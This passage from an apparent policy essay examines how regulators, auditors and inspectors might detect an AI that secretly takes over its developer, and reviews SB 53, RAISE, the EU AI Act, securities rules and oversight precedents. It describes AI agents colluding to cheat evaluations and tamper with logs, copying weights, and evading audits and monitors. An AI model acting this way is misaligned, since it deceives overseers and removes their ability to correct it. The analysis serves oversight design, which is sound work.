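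Christiano replies that gradual change causes its own delays, because there may never be a point when everyone recognises that things have gone wrong. For a while people really would be getting richer, and the loss of control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, he added that waiting could make the change impossible to reverse. Once people had delegated their work to roughly 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other workforce, and the AI workers could stop them from going back.

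This argument is more convincing for a whole society than for one company, because a society has no test of who is in charge. A developer's chief executive can test this by ordering a cluster of machines to shut down and sending somebody to check that it has, but a chief executive who has been deceived has no reason to try.

Rivalry would make stopping harder. In Karnofsky's imagined debate, every proposal to slow down meets the reply that a less cautious company, or another country, will go ahead. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he disagrees with the common view that developers would all slow down if they could only agree to, because too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out.

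But owners with proof that their AI was working against them would gain little by using it to beat a rival. The opponents of a halt in *AI 2027* argue that nobody has proved a takeover is happening, not that winning is worth one. Rivalry therefore does harm mainly by making people demand more proof, and the fourth premise depends heavily on the AI's ability to keep the evidence weak.

### Conspiracies and their traces

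The obvious objection is that thousands of copies could not keep up a deception without coordinating, and that coordination leaves records. Karnofsky addresses this in a footnote to his 2022 essay, where he suggests that the AIs might email each other. By 2025 he thought that many of the obstacles the AIs would face could come from having to coordinate, for instance with AIs at other companies.

The July attack offers evidence for both sides. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13. They spent days working out how to make a test's scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, 700 agents worked together on the attack, and the investigators reviewed more than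 70,000 messages and files. Agents can evidently organise on a large scale without permission and leave an extensive record when they do. But the outside investigators read that record only after the attack, and in an AI-dominated developer, other copies of the AI would read it first.

Copies of one model might also need to communicate less than human conspirators would. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that identical agents can all fail in the same way at once, and that a person monitoring them may mistake this for genuine agreement. A copy reviewing another's code could approve a harmful change without any message between them, because it would have written the same thing. While the plan is to wait, the copies have nothing to arrange, since each only has to do its job well.

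The objection is much stronger once the waiting ends. To spread beyond the company, the AI has to move its weights, money or computing work elsewhere. It can falsify the developer's books, but a bank that receives the money and a firm that rents out the servers keep separate records. Copies inside the developer could not alter those without breaking in or finding help. But such records would show only the last stage of a takeover, when little of S was left, and somebody would need a reason to look at them.

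## The case that outside checks need their own access to the company

Some researchers think outside checks could stop a developer that its AI had taken over, but only if outsiders had their own people inside the company and could read its records for themselves. Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published an early and detailed version of this view in April 2025. They pointed out that a US laboratory must register with the government before possessing Ebola virus, whereas nobody oversaw how AI companies used their unreleased models.

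### Two things an outsider might miss

In their first scenario, a developer gives an AI system the broad task of improving AI research. The system makes training three times cheaper, so the developer gives it more computing power and lets it run larger projects alone. It keeps meeting obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people arguing over its goals. Quietly working around them gets results, which the company rewards, so the habit grows until the system mainly seeks power. By then it may have made hidden copies of itself, taken full control of the data centres' software and altered monitoring tools.

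This system is easier to catch than Karnofsky's patient AI, because it starts breaking small rules early. Someone with access to the server logs who knew the rules could find months of minor violations.

Stix and colleagues also worry that research would become too fast for anyone to review. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If AI raised that to nine times, a company would make a year's normal progress in six months, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it is only a doubling, because tripling would mean a factor of 27 a year. Still, an inspector who came once a year would have two years' worth of changes to understand.

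In the other scenario, a small group of people at the company uses its AI to gather power, perhaps enough to overthrow an elected government. If the AI improved mainly through better software, the company would not need many more chips, so outsiders who tracked its hardware would notice nothing unusual. A data centre's electricity use would be a poor signal for the same reason. The managers might also belong to the group, and an inspector who relied on interviewing them would then learn nothing.

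### What Stix and colleagues recommend

Many leading developers have a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if they find them. Stix and colleagues want companies to apply these policies before a model's first internal use, and to test for scheming in particular. Depending on the results, a company might limit how much critical code the model can write by itself, or require several people to authorise an action, as with nuclear weapons. In the worst case it would not use the model at all. A strict limit on code would be expensive for Anthropic, because Claude now writes most of the code the company merges.

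Each company would also write an internal usage policy listing which employees and AI systems may use the model and for what. The policy would include AI systems because they increasingly use one another.

Two new bodies would enforce these rules. A team of employees would run the tests and apply the restrictions, and a more independent board would decide whether the company could use the model. Its members could be outside experts, or government officials once the models mattered enough to national security. The board could review usage every day, check permissions after a near miss and call in outside assessors. Software would alert it to unusual activity and lock out users who broke the rules.

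Selected government agencies would receive the test results, the usage policy and a description of the model's abilities by the time internal use began. They might be able to veto a decision in high-stakes cases. Stix and colleagues would tell the public much less, partly to avoid intensifying the race between developers.

Finally, companies and governments would write an emergency plan together. The company would also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the setting where it works. Any incident that undermined this argument would trigger the emergency plan. Ideally, a government agency would hold the plan and have the authority to investigate the cause of the incident and ask for changes.

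These proposals would force a company to make decisions it can now avoid, but they give outsiders less independent information than they appear to. The board would get most of its information from the employee team and the monitoring software, and in an AI-dominated developer the AI might be running both. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that a company may be able to overrule or disband an external board. They suggest that resident inspectors, like those in the nuclear industry, could review the company's records, but this idea, which would help most with these problems, appears only in a footnote.

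### Inspectors at reactors, drug trials and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors, usually at least two, at each nuclear power plant. The owner must give them an office and let them go wherever employees can go, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors can read records and watch people work. They cannot close a reactor themselves, but the commission can. Stix and colleagues note that reactors built only for research also need licences and undergo inspection, which makes them a useful precedent for AI that a company never sells.

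Inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while leaking coolant corroded a hole the size of a football in the lid of its reactor vessel. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressure. Because similar reactors had cracks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had considered ordering the plant to shut down for checks by the end of 2001, but it let the plant keep running into February. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the decision. The owner later paid $28 million over false statements its employees had made to the commission.

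A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send its trial protocol to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object and can halt the trial later. When the company applies to sell the drug, the agency receives data on individual patients and can redo the analysis. It can also send inspectors to the clinics where the trial took place.

Those inspectors found serious problems at a clinic where a doctor had fabricated data for a large safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek. But in January 2003, the FDA presented the trial to its outside advisers without telling them about the problems, and they recommended approval. The FDA later said it had relied on other evidence when it approved the drug in 2004. In 2007, after reports of severe liver damage, it withdrew two of the drug's three approved uses.

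Bank examiners have the broadest powers of the three. They work year-round at the largest US banks, and they can read the books and question the staff. Their agencies can demand changes, restrict a bank's growth and remove executives. If a bank fails, the government can take it over and replace its managers overnight. But examiners who spend years with the same bankers may come to share their views. In a 2009 review of supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its staff deferred too much to the banks.

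The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that noticing a problem can achieve little if nobody forces a change in time. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2021, supervisors had identified weaknesses in its plans for a sudden loss of deposits. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. N, the time outsiders take to notice, was short enough, but H, the time they take to force a change, had run to more than a year when the bank collapsed in about two days.

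In all these cases, the inspectors had good access, and the failures came from misplaced trust, slow decisions or findings that did not reach the right people. Better access to an AI developer would not fix those problems. Unlike a corroding reactor lid, a misaligned AI could also change its behaviour when an inspector arrived and edit the logs that the inspector reads. An inspector would therefore need some records that the AI could not reach, such as network traffic captured on the inspector's own equipment.

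A resident inspector would still help a lot if the managers suspected something was wrong and were going along with it. Employees who would never call a journalist might talk to an inspector they saw at lunch every day.

### The White House accord

In the United States, the nearest thing to an audit of every leading developer comes from a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed that they should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team and an independent external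 auditor or evaluator should both check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board should hear from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

This structure would be most useful against managers who preferred not to know, because the auditor's findings would also reach directors. It would help less if managers were deceived, unless the auditor could examine the systems directly.

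The signatories set dates on December 3. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that a roadmap for technical controls is also due in December, and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

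A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It would face no penalty under the accord if the auditor then found nothing or never reported. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The published commitments also don't settle what the auditor may see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both comply with the accord even if their audits differed greatly in quality. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls as its auditor, or leave the biggest risks out of the audit's scope and then advertise a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter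 rules, but her examples are realistic.

The scope of outside checks also depends on whether the law counts a company's internal use of its models as "deployment". Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that most could be read broadly enough to include internal use, though companies might prefer a narrower reading. An audit of only the models that customers use would miss internal use, which is where the takeover happens.

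### Whether developers would accept mandatory audits

A law could fill these gaps, but lawmakers have had trouble passing one. California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before enacting the bill. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, partly blames the companies. In early September 2026, when senior people at OpenAI were publicly warning about the pace of AI development, Bores wrote that tech companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states.

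OpenAI's response in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* concerned incident reporting and did not answer the charge about audits. The company said it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said he wanted such a policy and conceded that OpenAI did not have one.

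OpenAI agreed to an external auditor when it signed the accord a few weeks later. That is consistent with what Bores said, because a company can welcome an auditor it chooses, instructs and can replace, and still oppose one the law imposes. The difference would matter most in a takeover, when a company that wanted to hide something could let the auditor's contract lapse.

### How much an auditor could see

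*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to define how deep an audit should go. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if someone is trying to deceive them. Only that level is designed for anything like an AI-dominated developer, and it is also the most intrusive.

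Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues' organisation, argued in May 2026 that evaluators need "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, so its answers alone can mislead. White-box access helps with that problem, but showing that one model is sound would not prove that the company is. An auditor would also need to know which models were running, what permissions they had and whether the model under study was the one doing the company's work.

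Developers have mostly let outsiders in by invitation and for short periods. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, had only six days at OpenAI. Anthropic had METR review its 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Such visits can reveal a good deal, but a resident inspector can return the next day without asking permission.

The federal government may see more, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the government's arrangement with developers a de facto licensing system. Conner noted in October that the administration had not published the framework or made clear which models it covered. Staff at the government's AI testing centre now also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This informal reporting raises doubts about the centre's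 independence.

Audits would also have to be frequent. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. That is frequent for auditing, but an episode as short as the July attack could easily fall between two tests.

### Secrets, costs and conflicts of interest

Developers have good reason to fear leaks, because an inspector who understood a company's training methods would know things that are valuable to its rivals. Stix and colleagues suggest that outside experts sign confidentiality agreements and, if necessary, work on the premises in a secure environment that nothing can be taken out of. In return, the experts would be allowed to see the model's written reasoning and train it further, and would have enough time to do the job properly. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work with sensitive information,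 so secrecy alone is a weak reason to keep inspectors out.

But if inspectors can take nothing away from a captured company, they may have to do their analysis on the company's computers, where the AI could alter what they see. They could avoid this by using a machine that they own and have sealed themselves, and keeping it in the building. The company's secrets would not leave, and the AI would have no access to the inspectors' copy.

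Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for frontier developers. Desai warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller firms, and recommends matching the requirements to the risk. For a company as rich as Anthropic, the salaries of a few dozen inspectors would hardly matter. Delay would hurt it much more. If an outside board had to approve each new model before researchers could use it, a company might fall weeks behind a rival that faced no such rule, which is a strong argument for applying the rule to all competing companies.

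The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who will want to be hired again. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties and have their work independently reviewed.

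There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors affects how truthfully they report. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

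An AI version would be easy to design. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose the auditors and repeat some of their tests. The result may not carry over fully, because a second team can measure a chimney's smoke again, while a team repeating an AI audit might have to work from the same altered logs. But it does suggest that letting the company pick and pay its auditor, as the accord does, is a poor arrangement even when no AI is deceiving anyone.

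The auditors may also depend on AI themselves. A continuous audit of a whole developer would produce far more records than the investigators of the July attack had to review, and no team of people could read them all. If the auditors used the developer's own model to search the records, they would be relying on the model they were investigating to find the evidence against it.

Auditors could search the records with another company's model instead of the developer's, and plant known problems to see whether it found them. This would expose a careless model, but a misaligned one might recognise the planted problems and report only those. The auditors would still have to read a random sample of the records themselves, and choose it without the model's help.

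## What companies must report about AI they use internally

Developers rarely let inspectors or auditors search their records, so regulators depend mostly on what companies have to tell them. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first state law written for frontier developers, and it covers models they use only internally.

### What California asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must report on internal use. Anthropic, which Mowshowitz says took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, clearly qualifies. A lab that trained a frontier model, kept it for its own research and sold nothing would not have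 to report, even though all its use of the model would be internal.

Each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a developer taken over by its AI loosened its written rules, anyone could see the change, but an AI that already ran the company's monitoring would have little need to change them.

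Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Evading its developer's control is one way a model might cause such harm, but loss of control alone does not count as a catastrophic risk. The law lets the company choose how to assess the risk.

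Few people will read these summaries. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The attorney general and the office may pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries.

A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect managers whom an AI had deceived. A company that lies, fails to report or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic's revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

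### What counts as an incident

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Most of the definition depends on harm that has already happened. If somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or copies them, the company must report it only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The same goes for losing control of a model. An AI that copied itself to rented servers and waited there would have hurt nobody, so neither provision would apply.

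The exception fits the scenario much better. A company must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that found altered logs could argue that the model had changed them only to get a better score, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The company is the first to decide whether an incident is reportable, and if it decides that it isn't, the state may never learn of the incident.

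Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them for it. A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, send the person who complained a monthly update, and share the complaints with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee noticed a problem, directors could then hear about it even if management had chosen not to tell them.

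### What the legislature took out

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have given outsiders more information. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 was a narrower replacement, and legislators narrowed it again during the summer of 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the July version of the bill and the amendments the committee was adding. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53*, lists what legislators had since removed.

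| Subject | Bill in summer 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of internal use | Company publishes them, with redactions | Company sends the state confidential summaries |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Model deceiving its developer | Reportable outside tests designed to provoke it | Reportable if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
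| Ability to shut a model down | Company discloses whether it has it | No such duty |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

According to the September analysis, the narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the tech industry had lobbied for a weaker law. Anthropic, however, supported the bill, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

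Losing the audits may matter less than the change to the rule on weights. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, and would have checked only whether a company followed its own safety protocol. Copying its weights elsewhere is one of the clearest steps an AI could take to spread beyond its developer, and the July bill would have required the company to report it even if nobody had been hurt.

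Publishing the assessments would also have helped, because outside researchers could have compared successive assessments and asked why a risk was no longer listed. An AI could still have written a reassuring assessment, but it would have had to satisfy many more readers.

### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Kwon and Casper, its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's, including the quarterly summaries. RAISE gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years, which will give officials a list of the companies they oversee. But RAISE lacks whistleblower protections, and it covers only models that a company develops, deploys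 or operates at least partly in New York.

Illinois went further with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Legislators had modelled it on the other two states' laws (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), but it also requires an annual audit of a frontier developer's safety practices by an independent third party (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), the kind of duty that California dropped. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of all these tools, only the audit requires an outsider to examine the developer. If the auditor checks procedures rather than the systems themselves, a captured developer might pass easily, because its paperwork could be excellent.

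California may yet follow. In June 2026, two legislators put forward bills that would set standards for independent assessments of AI models (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*).

Federal law can pre-empt any of these state laws, which means displacing them where the two conflict. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, was still advising California on how to implement SB 53 in November 2026. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy,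 and warns that the state will need to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Whether internal use counts in Europe

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether those duties apply to a model that its developer uses only internally.

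The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. But the article on its scope mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act can still cover models used internally, based on recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that introduce the Act. If a developer builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. Most agents that work inside a developer would be systems in this sense, because they have tools, permissions and connections to the company's servers.

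The same recital also supports the opposite reading, because it excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that its research agents fall into this category, although that would be hard to maintain if the agents wrote the code for its products. Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so the most capable internal models should be covered. Recitals guide courts' interpretation but do not bind them, so whether the Act covers these models remains open until a court rules on it.

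A developer might also rely on the Act's exemptions for research. One covers systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read it narrowly: it would protect a deliberately misaligned model that safety researchers had built to study, but not a model that speeds up work on the company's next product. Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. This second exemption should end once a company starts to rely on a model for real work, but a model can go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone deciding that it has.

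Even on the broad reading, the EU would learn little about a model used only internally. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code requires them to assess risks throughout a model's life, but they don't have to submit a detailed report on its abilities and test results until they place it on the market. For an internal model, regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework.

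The Code is stronger on incidents. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody has been hurt, and the Code expressly includes cases where a model copies out its own weights. If a developer knew that its AI had begun to spread beyond the company, EU regulators would have a clearer right to be told than regulators in California, where the company is probably based.

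### Three gaps in the laws

In January 2026, before Illinois acted, Kwon and Casper compared these rules with a proposed federal law and found the same three weaknesses in all of them. They blame the weaknesses on an assumption lawmakers took from product regulation, that a company first develops something and then sells it.

SB 53 and RAISE both require a company's framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines "extensively". A developer could run a thousand agents on a new model for a month and still call it a trial rather than extensive use.

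They also rely on assessments made at particular moments, while an internal model keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January. Throughout February, the company trains it daily, gives it new tools and connects it to other systems. By March it may be able to do much more, but if the company considered each change too small to matter, it did not have to tell anyone. The next quarterly summary would describe a very different system from the one described in the previous summary.

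The remaining weakness is that outsiders know much less than the company does. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. That would be far more than any state receives, but officials would first have to know that there was a model worth asking about. This problem is narrower for the leading developers than Kwon and Casper suggest, because everyone knows which companies they are. Officials would still have to guess which of a company's internal models was doing the important work, and New York's registration scheme would not give them that information.

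Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without choosing between them. One is to impose duties once a company has used a certain amount of computing to run a model internally. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, but it would be useful in a possible takeover because a cloud provider or data centre owner could check it without relying on the developer's AI. Another remedy is to require continuous logs that an auditor can read. These would have to be kept where the AI couldn't reach them.

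### What a listed company must tell investors

A developer that sells shares to the public has separate duties meant to protect investors. Anthropic took these on when it listed in the United States in November 2026.

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must describe the material risks of buying them. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. After listing, the company publishes regular financial reports and must update its risk factors when they change.

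A listed company generally has four business days to announce certain events, rather than waiting for its next regular report. These include bankruptcy, the departure of a chief executive, the replacement of its auditor and a change in control of the company. A change in control means that people or firms have acquired the power to run the company, usually by buying shares, whereas a takeover by the company's own AI would leave its shareholders unchanged.

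The existing disclosure rule that best fits an AI takeover is probably the one on cybersecurity. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring public companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days. It defines these incidents broadly enough to include unauthorised activity on a company's own systems, so an AI that gave itself new permissions and altered logs might well qualify. But the four days begin only when the company decides that the incident is material, so the deadline doesn't apply to an incident the company hasn't discovered.

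The chief executive and the chief financial officer must also personally certify each regular report, and anyone who wilfully certifies a false one can go to prison for up to 20 years. This threat is far stronger than SB 53's fines and should worry managers who suspect a takeover and say nothing, but it would have no effect on managers who had been deceived.

The certificates depend on internal controls, the procedures meant to keep the accounts reliable. These controls should also detect any unauthorised use of the company's assets that is material, meaning large enough to distort its accounts. For an AI developer, that could include computing power diverted to an AI's own projects. Accountants often treat 5% of profit as a rough threshold for materiality. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, according to Mowshowitz, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion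 and a threshold of about $90 million. An AI could therefore use tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing power every quarter without the controls being required to detect it.

A newly listed company also does not have to publish management's assessment of its controls, or an auditor's opinion on them, until its second annual report, which for Anthropic will be in early 2028.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

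Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) in October to go public. The filing's risk factors are unusually long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Several of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 describe the early stages of a takeover quite closely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic telling investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour in internal use could undermine that work, plant weaknesses in the training of future models, or lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their aims, so its ability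 to measure their alignment "may decline". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a further warning that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

The warnings all describe what could or may happen, so an investor cannot learn from them whether Anthropic is in control today. A company whose managers had been deceived a month earlier could publish the same sentences as honestly as a sound company could. Lawyers add warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so a longer list next year would not prove that the danger had grown.

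Investors can sue a company for warning that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had found a flaw exposing users' data and then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. If Anthropic's managers knew that a model was already operating outside their controls, a warning that it might do so could mislead investors in the same way. A company can also owe damages to people who bought its shares if its prospectus contained errors, even if nobody at the company knew of them. But investors can sue over a hidden takeover only after somebody has discovered it.

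Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little about the risks to people other than investors. That follows from the purpose of these rules, under which a takeover matters if it would affect the share price.

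Anthropic publishes more about whether it currently controls its AI than securities law requires. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers internal use and some unreleased models, and explains how the company monitors them. The report argues that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment in a model, the case closest to a hidden takeover, is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude may well have found real mistakes, but if it was misaligned, it was reviewing the case for its own trustworthiness.

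### A takeover the day after a summary

Suppose a listed developer, covered by all these rules, sends California its quarterly summary on Monday, February 1, 2027. The next day, its AI begins to steer the company. The AI approves its own code changes, edits the logs and copies its weights to an outside server. The table shows what outsiders would receive if nobody noticed, and the deadlines the company would face if it discovered everything on February 22.

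| Rule | If nobody notices | If the company finds out on February 22 | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Next summary, about May 1 | Incident report by March 9 | The company's safety and legal staff |
| RAISE | Next summary, on a similar date | Incident report by February 25 | The same staff |
| Illinois audit | Next annual audit, once the duty applies | No earlier audit | An outside auditor, from the company's records |
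| EU Code of Practice | Nothing new about an internal model | Incident report by February 27 | The company's safety and legal staff |
| Securities rules | Next regular financial report | Announcement by February 26, if the company decides at once that the breach is material | Finance and legal staff; two executives certify the regular report |

If nobody at the company notices the takeover, the summary in May will not reveal it, because the summary will be based on the company's own assessment, which will rest on tests and logs that the AI has been able to alter for three months. Staff may also use the AI to draft the summary. The state would receive a reassuring document that the company believed, and then another in August. Reporting every three months limits N, the time outsiders take to notice, only if the company itself knows about the takeover.

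The dates in the third column are more encouraging, but they apply only if the company recognises what it has found. More likely, one engineer sees on February 22 that two copies of a log do not match. She tells her manager, who asks for an investigation, and the investigators use the company's AI to search the records. Until they reach a conclusion, the company can argue that it has not discovered an incident, so its 15 days have not begun. If the engineer works on safety risks, she could go straight to the attorney general. If she uses the anonymous channel instead, the directors might not see her complaint until the end of the quarter.

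The reporting duties would help most if managers suspected that the AI had taken over and wanted to carry on anyway, because they would have to lie in writing, several times and to several governments. A cautious lawyer might refuse to send a false summary. Each one sent would be a violation that an employee could report, and investigators could later compare it with what the managers had known.

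If the managers had lost control and wanted help, they could report the incident within hours. On California's form, they would give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may forward it to other authorities. But SB 53 gives neither the office nor the attorney general any power to order the AI shut down.

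## How hidden trouble inside companies has come to light

If a developer's own reports were reassuring but wrong, someone would have to discover the takeover another way. No AI takeover has come to light, so nobody can study how outsiders discover one. But economists have studied how outsiders discover corporate fraud, which executives also hide behind favorable reports.

### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, because they expected lawyers to sue over almost any serious fraud at a company worth suing, and discarded suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for little. For each remaining case, they read the press coverage to identify who had first revealed the fraud.

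No group stood out in the 2007 version of the paper, in which Dyck and colleagues credited employees with 19% of the discoveries, industry regulators with 16%, auditors and the press with 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission with only 6%. WNN's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010) gives slightly different figures from a later version with 216 cases, in which employees had 17%, short sellers 14.5% and financial analysts 13.8%. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they profit from exposing a company that others trust.

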